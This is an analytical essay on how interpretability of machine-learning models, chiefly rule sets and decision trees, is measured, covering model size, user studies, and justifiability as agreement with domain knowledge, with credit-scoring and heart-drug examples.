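# Plausibility as a measure of interpretability: justifiability, domain knowledge and intuitive correctness

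## Learned rules and the words used for understanding them

In machine learning, a program uses data to derive a procedure for making predictions, called a learned model. Interpretability is the umbrella term for how well people can understand such a model, and researchers have never agreed on how to measure it. Some count the parts of the model. Some check it against domain knowledge, meaning what specialists in the field held to be true before they saw the model. Others ask users whether they find the model plausible, meaning they would accept it as satisfactory or right. However, users can accept a model they have misread or reject one that is clear and correct, so what their answers measure is an open question.

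Much of the argument concerns rules, which are among the easiest learned models to read. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) gives this example: IF veil is white AND odor is foul THEN mushroom is poisonous. The part before THEN is the body of the rule, or antecedent. This rule has length two because its body contains two conditions. The part after THEN is the head, or consequent, which predicts the class (here poisonous rather than edible). An algorithm finds such rules by searching a table of recorded mushrooms for combinations of features that go with one class.

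Two numbers usually accompany a rule. Take an invented collection of 900 mushrooms, 50 of which have a white veil and a foul smell. Of those 50, 45 are poisonous and 5 are edible. Write *a* for the cases that meet the conditions and the prediction (45), *b* for the cases that meet the conditions but not the prediction (5), and *N* for all cases (900). Then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{45}{50} = 90\%, \qquad \text{support} = \frac{a}{N} = \frac{45}{900} = 5\%.$$

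Some authors give support as a plain count, which is 45 here. Support is easy to confuse with coverage, the number of cases that meet the conditions whatever their class, which is 50 here.

The 90% and 5% that Kliegr and colleagues print beside their rule are only illustrative. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) shows a rule learned from the Mushroom dataset, a standard test for rule learners with 8,124 records drawn from a field guide. The rule has one condition, a foul smell, and all 2,160 specimens that match it are poisonous, which gives it a confidence of 100% and a support of about 27%. High confidence alone means little, because a rule that matches a single mushroom and gets it right also scores 100%. An algorithm that tries thousands of combinations will find some rules like that by chance, so rule-learning software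 normally reports both numbers.

Rules also matter for models that are not written as rules. A decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in predictions, converts into one rule for each path from the first question to a prediction. Researchers also extract rules from neural networks, where the need is greater. Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists can know every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to connect its internal activity with features a person would recognise in the data.

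### Why anyone wants an interpretable model

The survey by Bibal and Frénay (2016), *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, lists the usual reasons for wanting interpretable models. One is trust, because doctors have to understand the reasoning behind a model's diagnosis before they accept it, especially when the diagnosis surprises them. Another is finding errors, since experts can spot an anomaly only in a model they can read. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. It might do well on the data at hand but would be useless in another hospital. A readable model can also be a source of knowledge, because an unexpected rule may be a hypothesis worth testing.

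Not everyone accepts that these aims require interpretability. Beisbart and Räz discuss the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that each aim can be stated and pursued without the concept. They also discuss Emily Sullivan, who holds that weak evidence connecting an opaque network to skin cancer hinders learning about the disease from it more than the opacity does. They reply to Krishnan that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. That seems right, though interpretability may need a different measure for each aim.

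In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The case led to a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the scoring company has a legal duty to describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might meet this duty, but handing over the algorithm does not.

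The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation of the US notice rules, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for refusing a loan. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted. The European court also requires the reason to be understandable, but neither the comment nor the court requires the applicant to find it convincing.

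### Two maps of the vocabulary

Researchers have used a dozen or so words for interpretability and related ideas, which Bibal and Frénay sort into two levels. The first level contains words they treat as synonyms of interpretability, chiefly understandability and comprehensibility, along with the closely related "mental fit". The second contains usability, acceptability, interestingness and justifiability (agreement with domain knowledge). These words name different problems, but a researcher must measure interpretability before measuring any of them.

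Their best example is a medical one from the computer scientist Alex Freitas. Doctors may reject a decision tree with only three nodes, even though they understand it perfectly well, because they think so simple a tree cannot represent a complex medical situation. The tree is interpretable but not acceptable, so the two words cannot mean the same thing. In *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, a short summary of the survey, Bibal and Frénay (2016) likewise describe usability in terms of users rejecting a model although its accuracy is good enough.

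The terms at the first level are not always treated as synonyms. Bibal and Frénay also report that Stefan Rüping split interpretability into understandability, accuracy and efficiency. He included accuracy because anyone can produce a trivial statement that is easy to understand but has no connection with the data. He included efficiency because a person with unlimited time could perhaps understand any model.

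Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three aspects of interpretability and illustrate two of them with weather examples. The syntactic aspect is whether a person can follow the model and apply it. The epistemic aspect is whether the model is consistent with what is already known. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply but conflicts with what people know about weather. The pragmatic aspect is whether the model serves its purpose. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to follow and fits experience, but few people would accept it as a weather forecast.

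| Terms | Bibal and Frénay | Fürnkranz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, comprehensibility, mental fit | Interpretability itself | Syntactic aspect of interpretability |
| Justifiability | A different problem that depends on interpretability | Epistemic aspect of interpretability |
| Usability, acceptability, interestingness | Different problems that depend on interpretability | Pragmatic aspect of interpretability |

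Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are nearly the same. They disagree with Bibal and Frénay about whether the lower two rows are part of interpretability or only depend on it. For Bibal and Frénay, the doctors' rejection of the three-node tree is not evidence against its interpretability, whereas under Fürnkranz and colleagues' scheme the tree falls short in one of interpretability's three aspects.

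This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects what a survey of users' acceptance measures. If acceptance is part of interpretability, the survey measures one component of interpretability; otherwise, it measures something that comes after it. Both views treat understanding as a precondition for acceptance, so a user's rejection of a model does not by itself show whether they could not follow the model or followed it and disliked it.

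The vocabulary has not settled since. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) relates justifiability to being able to defend, audit and challenge a model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainability* uses "plausibility" for agreement with domain knowledge, which rule researchers call justifiability, and applies it to explanations of a model rather than to the model itself. This change in what is being judged matters more than the change of word, because a mushroom rule makes the prediction itself, while an explanation of a neural network is separate from the network and can be convincing without being faithful, meaning accurate about what the network did.

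### Measuring by formula and measuring with people

Bibal and Frénay find two ways of measuring interpretability. One is to compute a number from the model, such as the number of conditions in a rule set or nodes in a tree. This takes almost no effort, gives the same result every time, and can be used directly in a learning algorithm, which then balances accuracy against complexity as it builds the model.

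Counting conditions doesn't work for comparing different kinds of model, because some, such as neural networks, have no conditions to count. Andreas Backhaus and Udo Seiffert tried to get round this by grading model types on three criteria: whether the model selects features from the input, whether it supplies typical examples of each class, and whether its parameters directly encode the boundary between classes. Support vector machines, which classify by means of such a boundary, all score one out of three, so the grade can't distinguish a simple one from a very complex one. Freitas has a more fundamental objection to counting, which is that it ignores meaning. Replacing "odor is foul" with "picked on an odd-numbered day" in the mushroom rule wouldn't change the rule's length.

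The other way is to ask users, who can compare a tree with a list of rules and who react to a model's content as well as its length. However, they always judge a representation of the model, and the same model may be clear as a table but impossible to follow as a paragraph. Their answers are also hard to quantify, and users cannot give feedback at every step of a learning algorithm.

"Bringing in users" also covers two different procedures. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson collected opinions by showing people pairs of models and asking which was more understandable. Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested people's skill at working with trees, tables and written rules, and recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence.

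People's ratings of their own understanding can differ widely from their tested understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort time series, plotted as curves, into two classes. A highlight on each curve was meant to mark the stretch that determined the AI's decision, and the researchers controlled how far it overlapped the true stretch. With fully correct highlights, people predicted 69% of the test cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With 70% and 55% overlap, they predicted 54% and 53% correctly. Yet 40% and 37% of the people in those two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct highlights. Averaged over all groups, no self-rating had a correlation above 0.24 with tested accuracy.

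The task was deliberately abstract so that nobody could rely on knowledge of a field, and people may judge their own understanding better when the subject is familiar. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test.

Testing also has problems, because prediction and description are both reasonable signs of understanding but can give different results. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who had correct highlights and predicted at least 80% of the cases, only 12 could name the pattern that the AI used.

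A comprehension test can also be too easy to distinguish between models, even when people have different preferences among them. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), 92–100% of answers about four forms of a financial rule were correct, but preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based forms in 72%. The questions covered only how a stated condition affected the prediction, so a harder test might have found differences in comprehension too.

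Bibal and Frénay wrote in 2016 that the literature had almost no answer to whether the formulas track what users understand. Some evidence now exists, and it does not support the formulas. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) found that people correctly predicted an algorithm's output 85% of the time when it was compact, "available" and "aligned" (the paper's terms), and 54% of the time when it lacked at least one of these properties. They found no evidence that compactness alone helped.

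Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven formulas with the ratings of 167 people. Counterfactual explanations describe how an input would have to change for the model to predict something else. Across all 85 explanations, only one formula correlated with overall rated quality, at 0.31, and the other six stayed below 0.1. Several formulas correlated with the ratings on the mushroom dataset, but the correlations mostly had the opposite sign on the obesity dataset, and none were significant on the heart disease dataset. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

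Participants in that study answered separate questions about whether an explanation was understandable, plausible, accurate, detailed enough and satisfying, but a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in their answers. When people rate an explanation as plausible, they may largely be reporting a good general impression of it.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they checked only papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases about human testing. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which they cite, put the share at one in five. But studies with users are clearly a minority, and *Evaluation Cards for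 XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, also finds that researchers rely much more on formulas. In the studies that did involve people, Suh and colleagues often found crude questions, such as asking participants to answer yes or no to whether they thought the method was explainable.

Kliegr and colleagues nevertheless propose to measure interpretability by plausibility. They consider counting a weak measure because a rule's size does not indicate whether its content makes sense. They concede that a person who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it, and they ultimately want perceived plausibility to match how well the data support the rule. That would require a second measurement, of whether people are right to believe what they believe. It is unclear whether perceived plausibility can serve as the measure of interpretability without one.

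## Model size as a measure of comprehensibility

Comprehensibility, meaning how well a person can follow a model and apply it correctly to new cases, has a more exact definition than most of the words around it. Fürnkranz and colleagues take the definition from Muggleton and colleagues (2018). One model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain. Write $e(m)$ for the share of those cases in which people misapply model $m$. Then

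$$m_1 \text{ is more comprehensible than } m_2 \iff e(m_1) < e(m_2).$$

Under this definition, a mistake is an answer that differs from the model's, and the model may itself be wrong. If a rule classifies a deadly mushroom as edible, someone who reads the rule and answers "edible" has understood it correctly. The definition also only ranks models, and the ranking depends on who applies them, so one of two models could be more comprehensible to doctors and the other to patients.

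Muggleton and colleagues also timed how long people inspected a learned definition, and recorded how often people recognised the concept behind it and how long they took to name it. A person who reads "X is a parent of a parent of Y" and answers "grandparent" has presumably understood the definition. But naming also draws on prior knowledge, so Fürnkranz and colleagues think these experiments measure some agreement with that knowledge as well as comprehension.

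All of these measures require human participants. Most researchers have instead counted the parts of the model and assumed that smaller models are easier to understand.

### How size became the stand-in

In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, one of the founders of rule learning, proposed what became known as the comprehensibility postulate: the descriptions a learning program produces should resemble the way people represent knowledge. He did not mention length in the postulate. But a program also has to choose among the unlimited number of hypotheses that fit its data, and Michalski noted that the usual criterion was simplicity. He cited philosophers of science on this, including H. R. Post, who had warned in 1960 against judging a theory's simplicity by its linguistic form alone, as counting conditions does.

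A good technical reason to prefer short rules is to avoid overfitting, where a model matches its training data closely but predicts new cases badly. Given 900 mushrooms, a program could write 900 rules, each listing every feature of one mushroom. If no two identical mushrooms belonged to different classes, these rules would classify all 900 correctly but be nearly useless for other mushrooms. There are also more possible long rules than short ones. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 40 possible rule bodies with one condition and 9,120 with three, so some three-condition body is much more likely to fit by luck.

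Occam's razor, the medieval principle that one should not multiply entities without necessity, gave this preference a respectable ancestry. The principle of minimum description length gave it a formula. The best model $M$ of data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model's description and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of what remains to be written down about the data once the model is known. An empty model costs nothing but leaves all the data to be described, while a perfect model leaves nothing but may be very long itself.

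These arguments are about prediction, and even there they are open to dispute. Pruning a model (cutting back its conditions or branches) often improves its predictions. But Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that it is wrong to expect the simpler of two models with the same training error to do better on new cases. Domingos kept Occam's razor only as a preference for the more comprehensible model. If Domingos is right, the case for small models depends on people finding them easier to understand. Michael Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that they do, or that size is the only thing that affects how easily people understand a model.

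Researchers still measured comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues give as a typical example the rule learner ICRM, whose designers aimed to maximise comprehensibility by minimising the number of rules and conditions. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) scores models by multiplying the number of rules by the average number of conditions per rule. Its new method averages 23.7 over ten datasets and the older rule learner RIPPER 31.4, compared with 228.6 for the tree learner CART and 1,068.6 for C4.5, another tree learner.

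Rule counts are only comparable if a "rule" is roughly the same thing in each model. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), some of the rules are pieces of Python code. In one setting, 100 models kept 625 rules in total, about six each, but the median model had 81.5 lines of code. The paper sensibly reports lines of code and tests as well as rules, though all three measures are still counts.

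### Freitas's objection

Freitas objects that model size is purely syntactic and so does not account for the content of the conditions, on which people's understanding depends. Freitas concludes that a measure of comprehensibility has to reflect what the terms mean in their domain.

The first premise is clearly true. The second is harder to assess because only some of the usual examples concern comprehensibility as just defined.

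If the only question in the three-node tree that doctors understand but reject is "Fever?", anyone could apply the tree easily. By Muggleton and colleagues' definition, it is then about as comprehensible as a model can be. The example shows that size is a bad guide to whether doctors will accept a model, but not that size is a bad measure of comprehensibility.

A model that always predicts the majority class is also easy to comprehend, because it has no conditions and nobody can misapply it. Fürnkranz and colleagues agree, but say its faults lie in justifiability and plausibility. It would fare worse under a definition they attribute to Dhurandhar and colleagues, by which a model is interpretable to the extent that its information improves someone else's performance. The majority-class model helps only a person who did not know which class was larger.

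Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a better counterexample from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named for a president. These directions are short and might compress a long route into one sentence, but most drivers would soon get lost. Here a small model does lead to many mistakes, because of the content of its conditions.

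So Munroe's example supports Freitas's second premise but doesn't fully establish the conclusion, because a researcher could weight each condition by the work needed to check it, without describing the whole domain. Those weights would still vary from person to person, since a historian will recognise more presidents than a tourist. Popowski et al. note more generally that two users may understand a concept differently, and a third may never have encountered it. A researcher who wanted a measure to take account of meaning would therefore have to specify whose understanding it measured, and the measure would lose some of the objectivity that makes counting attractive.

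### What happened when researchers asked people

Early evidence did not favour small models. Fürnkranz and colleagues report a 1993 study in which Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree learner's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical model that gives every attribute a weight for or against the diagnosis. These explanations differed in form as well as length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The experts were also judging which explanations they would accept, and they may have understood the short rules without difficulty.

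In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson had students compare pairs of models from two standard datasets: Labor, about employment contracts, and Contact Lenses, about which lenses suit which patients. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that 100 students took part, though others say 50. The students found larger models more understandable on Labor but less understandable on Contact Lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attributed this to the students knowing something about employment but little about fitting lenses, so that the extra steps in a larger model helped them see how it reached its decision on the familiar subject but only gave them more to read on the unfamiliar one.

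This is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to establish it, because they differ in more than familiarity. Another limitation is that the researchers estimated the students' knowledge of each domain. The result also consists of opinions about understanding, and the experiment by Baer and colleagues showed that such opinions can be a poor guide to actual understanding.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested how well 51 business students could use models in four formats: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in one formula. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables,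 which they also voted the easiest to use.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe this experiment as evidence that larger models are harder to understand, while Freitas describes it as showing the opposite. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, supports the first reading, reporting that accuracy and confidence fell and answer times rose with larger models. The same paper argues that size is a poor measure of comprehensibility, so Piltaver and colleagues had no obvious motive for reading the result that way, and Freitas's description is very probably mistaken. Fürnkranz and colleagues note, however, that the effect was weaker in parts of the study and that the students may have known nothing about the subject matter. Allahyari and Lavesson also found smaller models easier under that condition.

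### The most detailed test

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, used trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects, so that unfamiliarity with the subject could not explain the results. Respondents classified animals, explained what would have to change for an animal to end up in another class, checked statements against the tree, and looked for unusual members of a class. They then rated trees for comprehensibility and compared them in pairs. Of the 69 respondents, who ranged from students to data-mining researchers, 52 answered all 98 questions and 17 did only the first task.

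The number of leaves, the end points where a tree gives its prediction, predicted the ratings very well, although the team had started out sceptical of size. Across eleven trees, its correlation with average rated difficulty was 0.97. The correlation was 0.88 for the total number of nodes, 0.57 for the depth of the tree, and only 0.17 for the number of branches at each question.

The paired comparisons show how size ranks against other properties. People answered on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the two trees were equally comprehensible.

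| Comparison | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Graphical tree over plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves over 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names over random names | 1.54 |
| Colour-coded drawing over a plainer one | 1.1 |
| Ordered layout over random layout | 0.56 |
| Depth 2 against depth 4, both with 9 leaves | 0.15 (no clear preference) |

The comparison of names comes close to a direct test of Freitas's second premise. The researchers replaced the names of attributes, values and classes with meaningless ones but kept the structure, so every count stayed the same. People found the tree considerably harder to comprehend, an effect nearly as large as that of going from 4 leaves to 10. The result is based on a single opinion question, so the exact size of the difference should be treated with caution, but it suggests that Pazzani was right to doubt that size is the only factor.

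More leaves made people slower and made non-trivial questions feel harder, but had little effect on whether they answered correctly. In the classification task, which is closest to Muggleton and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility, people were right 97.6% of the time, and the remaining errors looked random. The study therefore showed that smaller trees took less effort, but not that they were more comprehensible by that definition. The trees had at most 11 leaves, and errors might well appear with larger ones, as they did for Huysmans and colleagues' students.

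Answer time and difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to read to answer the question. In the classification task, reading one level deeper significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 statistical tests and rated difficulty in 16. The total size of a tree matters less to somebody who needs only one path through it. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes local complexity, the number of conditions in the rule or path that applies to a case, from global complexity, which covers the whole model.

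Piltaver and colleagues turned this into a measure. For a tree with $n$ leaves,

$$c_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l\, d_l,$$

where $d_l$ is the number of questions on the way to leaf $l$ and $w_l$ is a weight that the user chooses. Take two trees with four leaves each. In the first, every leaf is two questions deep. In the second, the leaves are one, two, three and three questions deep. With all weights set to 1, the scores are 8 and 9, so the first tree looks slightly simpler. Now suppose that 80% of cases end at the second tree's shallowest leaf, 10% at the next and 5% at each of the others, and let the weights be these shares. The second tree scores

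$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.3,$$

against 2.0 for the first, whose leaves all have the same depth. A person using the second tree answers 1.3 questions on average, though a count of leaves would call the two trees equal.

With equal weights, $c_1$ correlated at 0.74 with people's ratings. A second measure, which adds up the branches at each question along the path, reached 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by the share of cases. Neither beat the simple count of leaves. That may be because people rated whole trees, where global complexity matters. Eleven trees are also too few to separate correlations this close. Piltaver and colleagues say their measures take account of meaning, since a user can give more weight to an important class. But a tree would still get the same score if its names were replaced with random ones, so the measures don't meet Freitas's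 demand.

Accuracy also varied with the respondents' background. When looking for unusual members of a class, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. A number computed from the tree alone cannot reflect this difference, and a tree small enough for one group may be too large for the other.

### Why counting is still useful

More recent work mostly agrees that size affects effort. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 people responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables, or contained more separate ideas to keep in mind. The experiment tested explanations rather than complete models. According to the review, user studies of explanations also often contradict one another.

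In *How Simple Can It Get?*, people rated all three simplified versions of a financial rule as easier than the longer original formula, and few preferred the original in practice. Nearly everyone understood all four versions, so the gain was again in perceived ease. Simplifying also reduced accuracy, and the paper compares each gain in ease with the accuracy lost.

Popowski et al. write that changing to a simpler type of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand it. This is a reason not to define comprehensibility as size, or to assume that any tree is easier to understand than any neural network, but it is a weaker objection to comparing sizes within one type of model. Bibal and Frénay suggest that a very simple support vector machine may be more interpretable than a very complex decision tree, which is a reason to consider size even in models that researchers usually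 dismiss as opaque.

The strongest practical reason to measure comprehensibility by size is still that size is objective and a learning algorithm can optimise it. Limiting a model's size also limits how much work its readers may have to do. A tree with a thousand conditions may be easy to use, since each case follows a single path, but checking the whole tree for errors means reading all of it. If two trees use the same vocabulary, are drawn in the same style and predict equally well, the smaller one is usually the better choice.

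Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that a shorter model of the same kind takes less effort to read, though they add that a page of careful explanation can be clearer than one dense paragraph with the same information. They dispute the assumption that people will also find the shorter model more convincing. Even if they are right, short models may have another advantage. Kliegr, one of those colleagues, argues in a doctoral thesis that making rule-based models more concise can reduce the effect of many of the cognitive biases that distort how people read them. If so, a designer might have good reason to keep a rule short even when readers would find a longer one easier to believe.

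## Justifiability: agreement with domain knowledge

A model can be short and easy to apply but still lack justifiability, or agreement with domain knowledge. David Martens, Bart Baesens and other Belgian researchers, who built models for banks and telephone companies, gave the term this meaning. By 2006 they were extending a rule learner called AntMiner+ to search among rules that experts considered logical.

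Martens's 2008 doctoral thesis required a model to be accurate, comprehensible and justifiable before a company used it. A later thesis from the same group, Verbeke's *Profit driven data mining in massive customer networks* (2012), defines a justifiable model as one that is intuitively correct and in line with domain knowledge. Verbeke was predicting churn, or which customers would leave a mobile operator. Domain knowledge suggested that customers are more likely to leave for a cheaper operator when their contract charges more for calls at peak times. Verbeke expects users to reject a model that predicts the opposite.

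Small models can also fail this requirement. On public churn data, Verbeke found that the rule learner RIPPER produced small, comprehensible rule sets that could still violate domain knowledge. AntMiner+ produced rules that were comprehensible, accurate and consistent with domain knowledge, because the researchers could impose that knowledge in advance.

Fürnkranz and colleagues turn the idea into a comparison. Write $v(m)$ for the number of constraints that model $m$ violates, where the constraints come from the user's prior knowledge. Then

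$$m_1 \text{ is more justifiable than } m_2 \iff v(m_1) < v(m_2).$$

They present this as a slight generalisation of Martens and Baesens's idea, but it also changes whose knowledge counts. A user may be a specialist, a patient or a loan applicant, and a patient's prior knowledge of medicine may be mistaken.

### When intuition and knowledge disagree

The Belgian definition has two parts, intuitive correctness and agreement with domain knowledge. Verbeke's Dutch summary joins them with "in other words", as though they were the same thing. They more or less are for telephone tariffs, but in cardiology some intuitive ideas have contradicted domain knowledge and some counterintuitive ones have agreed with it.

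Beta-blockers are drugs that reduce the body's stimulation of the heart. *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* recounts that textbooks of the 1970s taught that these drugs weaken the heart's contractions, slow its rate and lower blood pressure. In heart failure the heart already pumps too weakly, so most doctors thought patients with the condition should not take beta-blockers. According to *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*, that remained the official view until the late 1990s.

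Large trials then reversed it. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* gives the results of two. In CIBIS-II, with 2,647 patients, 11.8% of those on the beta-blocker bisoprolol died over an average of 1.3 years, against 17.3% on placebo. In MERIT-HF, with 3,991 patients, 7.2% of those on metoprolol had died after one year, against 11.0% on placebo. Beta-blockers are now a basic treatment for patients whose main heart chamber pumps out 40% or less of its blood at each beat.

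Suppose a program had learned the rule IF heart failure AND beta-blocker THEN lower risk of death. In 1975 the rule would have neither agreed with domain knowledge nor seemed intuitively correct. Today it agrees with domain knowledge, but it still looks wrong to someone who knows only that the drug weakens the heartbeat.

The opposite case concerns heart attack survivors. Some have frequent extra heartbeats, and doctors thought suppressing these might prevent sudden death. *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators* describes clinicians of the 1980s and 1990s as optimistic that anti-arrhythmic drugs would do so.

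The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs lowers the risk of death after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. The investigators ended the comparison early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying and 3.6 times the risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. A rule that these drugs lower the risk of death after a heart attack would have been intuitively correct, but following it would have caused more deaths.

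It is less clear whether that rule agreed with domain knowledge when CAST began in 1987. Many clinicians believed it, but safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, which is partly why the trial took place. If domain knowledge means whatever specialists believe at the time, a model can gain or lose justifiability without changing. If it means only what good evidence supports, someone has to judge the evidence before measuring justifiability.

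Domain knowledge also applies only within a certain scope. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from patients with a previous heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. A researcher who encoded the extended findings as a constraint would penalise models for contradicting something that CAST never tested.

Authors differ on whether justifiability means agreement with intuition or with domain knowledge. *Explainable AI for Operational Research* (De Bock, Coussement and colleagues, 2023) defines it as agreement with the intuition of domain experts, but its main example of measuring it is a method that checks models against domain knowledge written as explicit constraints. Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition could fit either meaning, depending on whether the user's constraints come from a hunch or from evidence.

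A formula can only use knowledge that someone has written down, so it captures intuitive correctness only to the extent that whoever wrote the constraints shared the intuitions of the model's users. Measuring intuitive correctness directly requires asking those users, which is how researchers measure plausibility.

### What a constraint looks like

*Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposed a taxonomy of constraints. As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, some constraints concern a single variable and others concern several, such as a preference for one group of variables over another. Constraints can also be hard, meaning a justifiable model must satisfy them, or soft, meaning a model is better if it does. A lender might treat "more missed payments never improve a credit score" as a hard constraint and "prefer repayment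 history to postcode" as a soft one.

The most common constraint on one variable is monotonicity. Let $f$ be the risk that a model predicts, $x_j$ the input of interest and $x_{-j}$ all the other inputs. The model is monotonically increasing in $x_j$ if

$$x_j \le x_j' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_j, x_{-j}) \le f(x_j', x_{-j})$$

for every pair of values $x_j, x_j'$ and every setting of the other inputs. For a decreasing relation, the second inequality turns round. Where the model predicts classes instead of numbers, the classes need an order, such as good, fair and poor.

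A rule set might grant a loan to applicants with no missed payments, refuse those with one or two, and grant it to those with three or more. Someone with two missed payments could then get the loan by missing another, so the rule set would break the constraint. A program can find such rules in real data if, for example, the few people on record with three missed payments all happened to repay.

The condition that the other inputs stay fixed matters. In a bank's records, people with large debts may default less often than people with small ones, because the bank lends large sums mainly to the rich. This doesn't contradict the belief that debt raises risk, since the belief is about people with the same income.

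Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, define constraints that compare two variables. In their main example, being more than 60 days late with a payment is worse than being 30 to 59 days late. Let $x_\beta$ count the longer delays and $x_\gamma$ the shorter ones. The model satisfies strong pairwise monotonicity if

$$f(x_\beta,\, x_\gamma + c) \le f(x_\beta + c,\, x_\gamma)$$

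for every positive $c$ and all values of the inputs. In words, adding long delays must raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding the same number of short ones.

Chen and Ye show how a model can satisfy the simple constraint on each variable and still violate this one. Their example model calculates a separate risk for each kind of delay and adds the two.

| Short delays | Long delays | True risk of default | Additive model |
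|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 50% |

If the training data contain nobody with one short and one long delay, the additive model fits the data perfectly. But it predicts a 50% risk for such a borrower, higher than the 40% for someone with two long delays, so the borrower could lower their predicted risk by leaving the shorter debt unpaid for another month. Testing accuracy on similar data would not reveal this problem, but checking the model against the constraint would.

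Their weaker version makes the comparison only when the two counts are equal. They apply it to recent and older late payments. A recent one should usually count for more, but a first late payment long ago might reasonably change the score more than a tenth one last month.

A program can check some of these constraints even when nobody can read the model. For a model whose output changes smoothly, Chen and Ye test for an increasing relation by checking that the slope of $f$ with respect to the variable never falls below zero. Such checks bear on a disagreement about whether justifiability requires comprehensibility. De Bock and colleagues treat understanding the model as a precondition, as do Fürnkranz and colleagues. Verbeke says that a company that wants justifiability will typically want comprehensibility too, "although not necessarily", because further processing can test an opaque model.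 Verbeke is right about monotonicity, but someone still has to read the model to check it against knowledge that nobody has put into a formula.

### From constraints to a score

Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition counts violated constraints. The majority-class model satisfies every monotonicity constraint because its prediction never changes, yet they criticise its justifiability. To give it a lower score, the user has to add another kind of constraint, for example that missed payments must affect the result.

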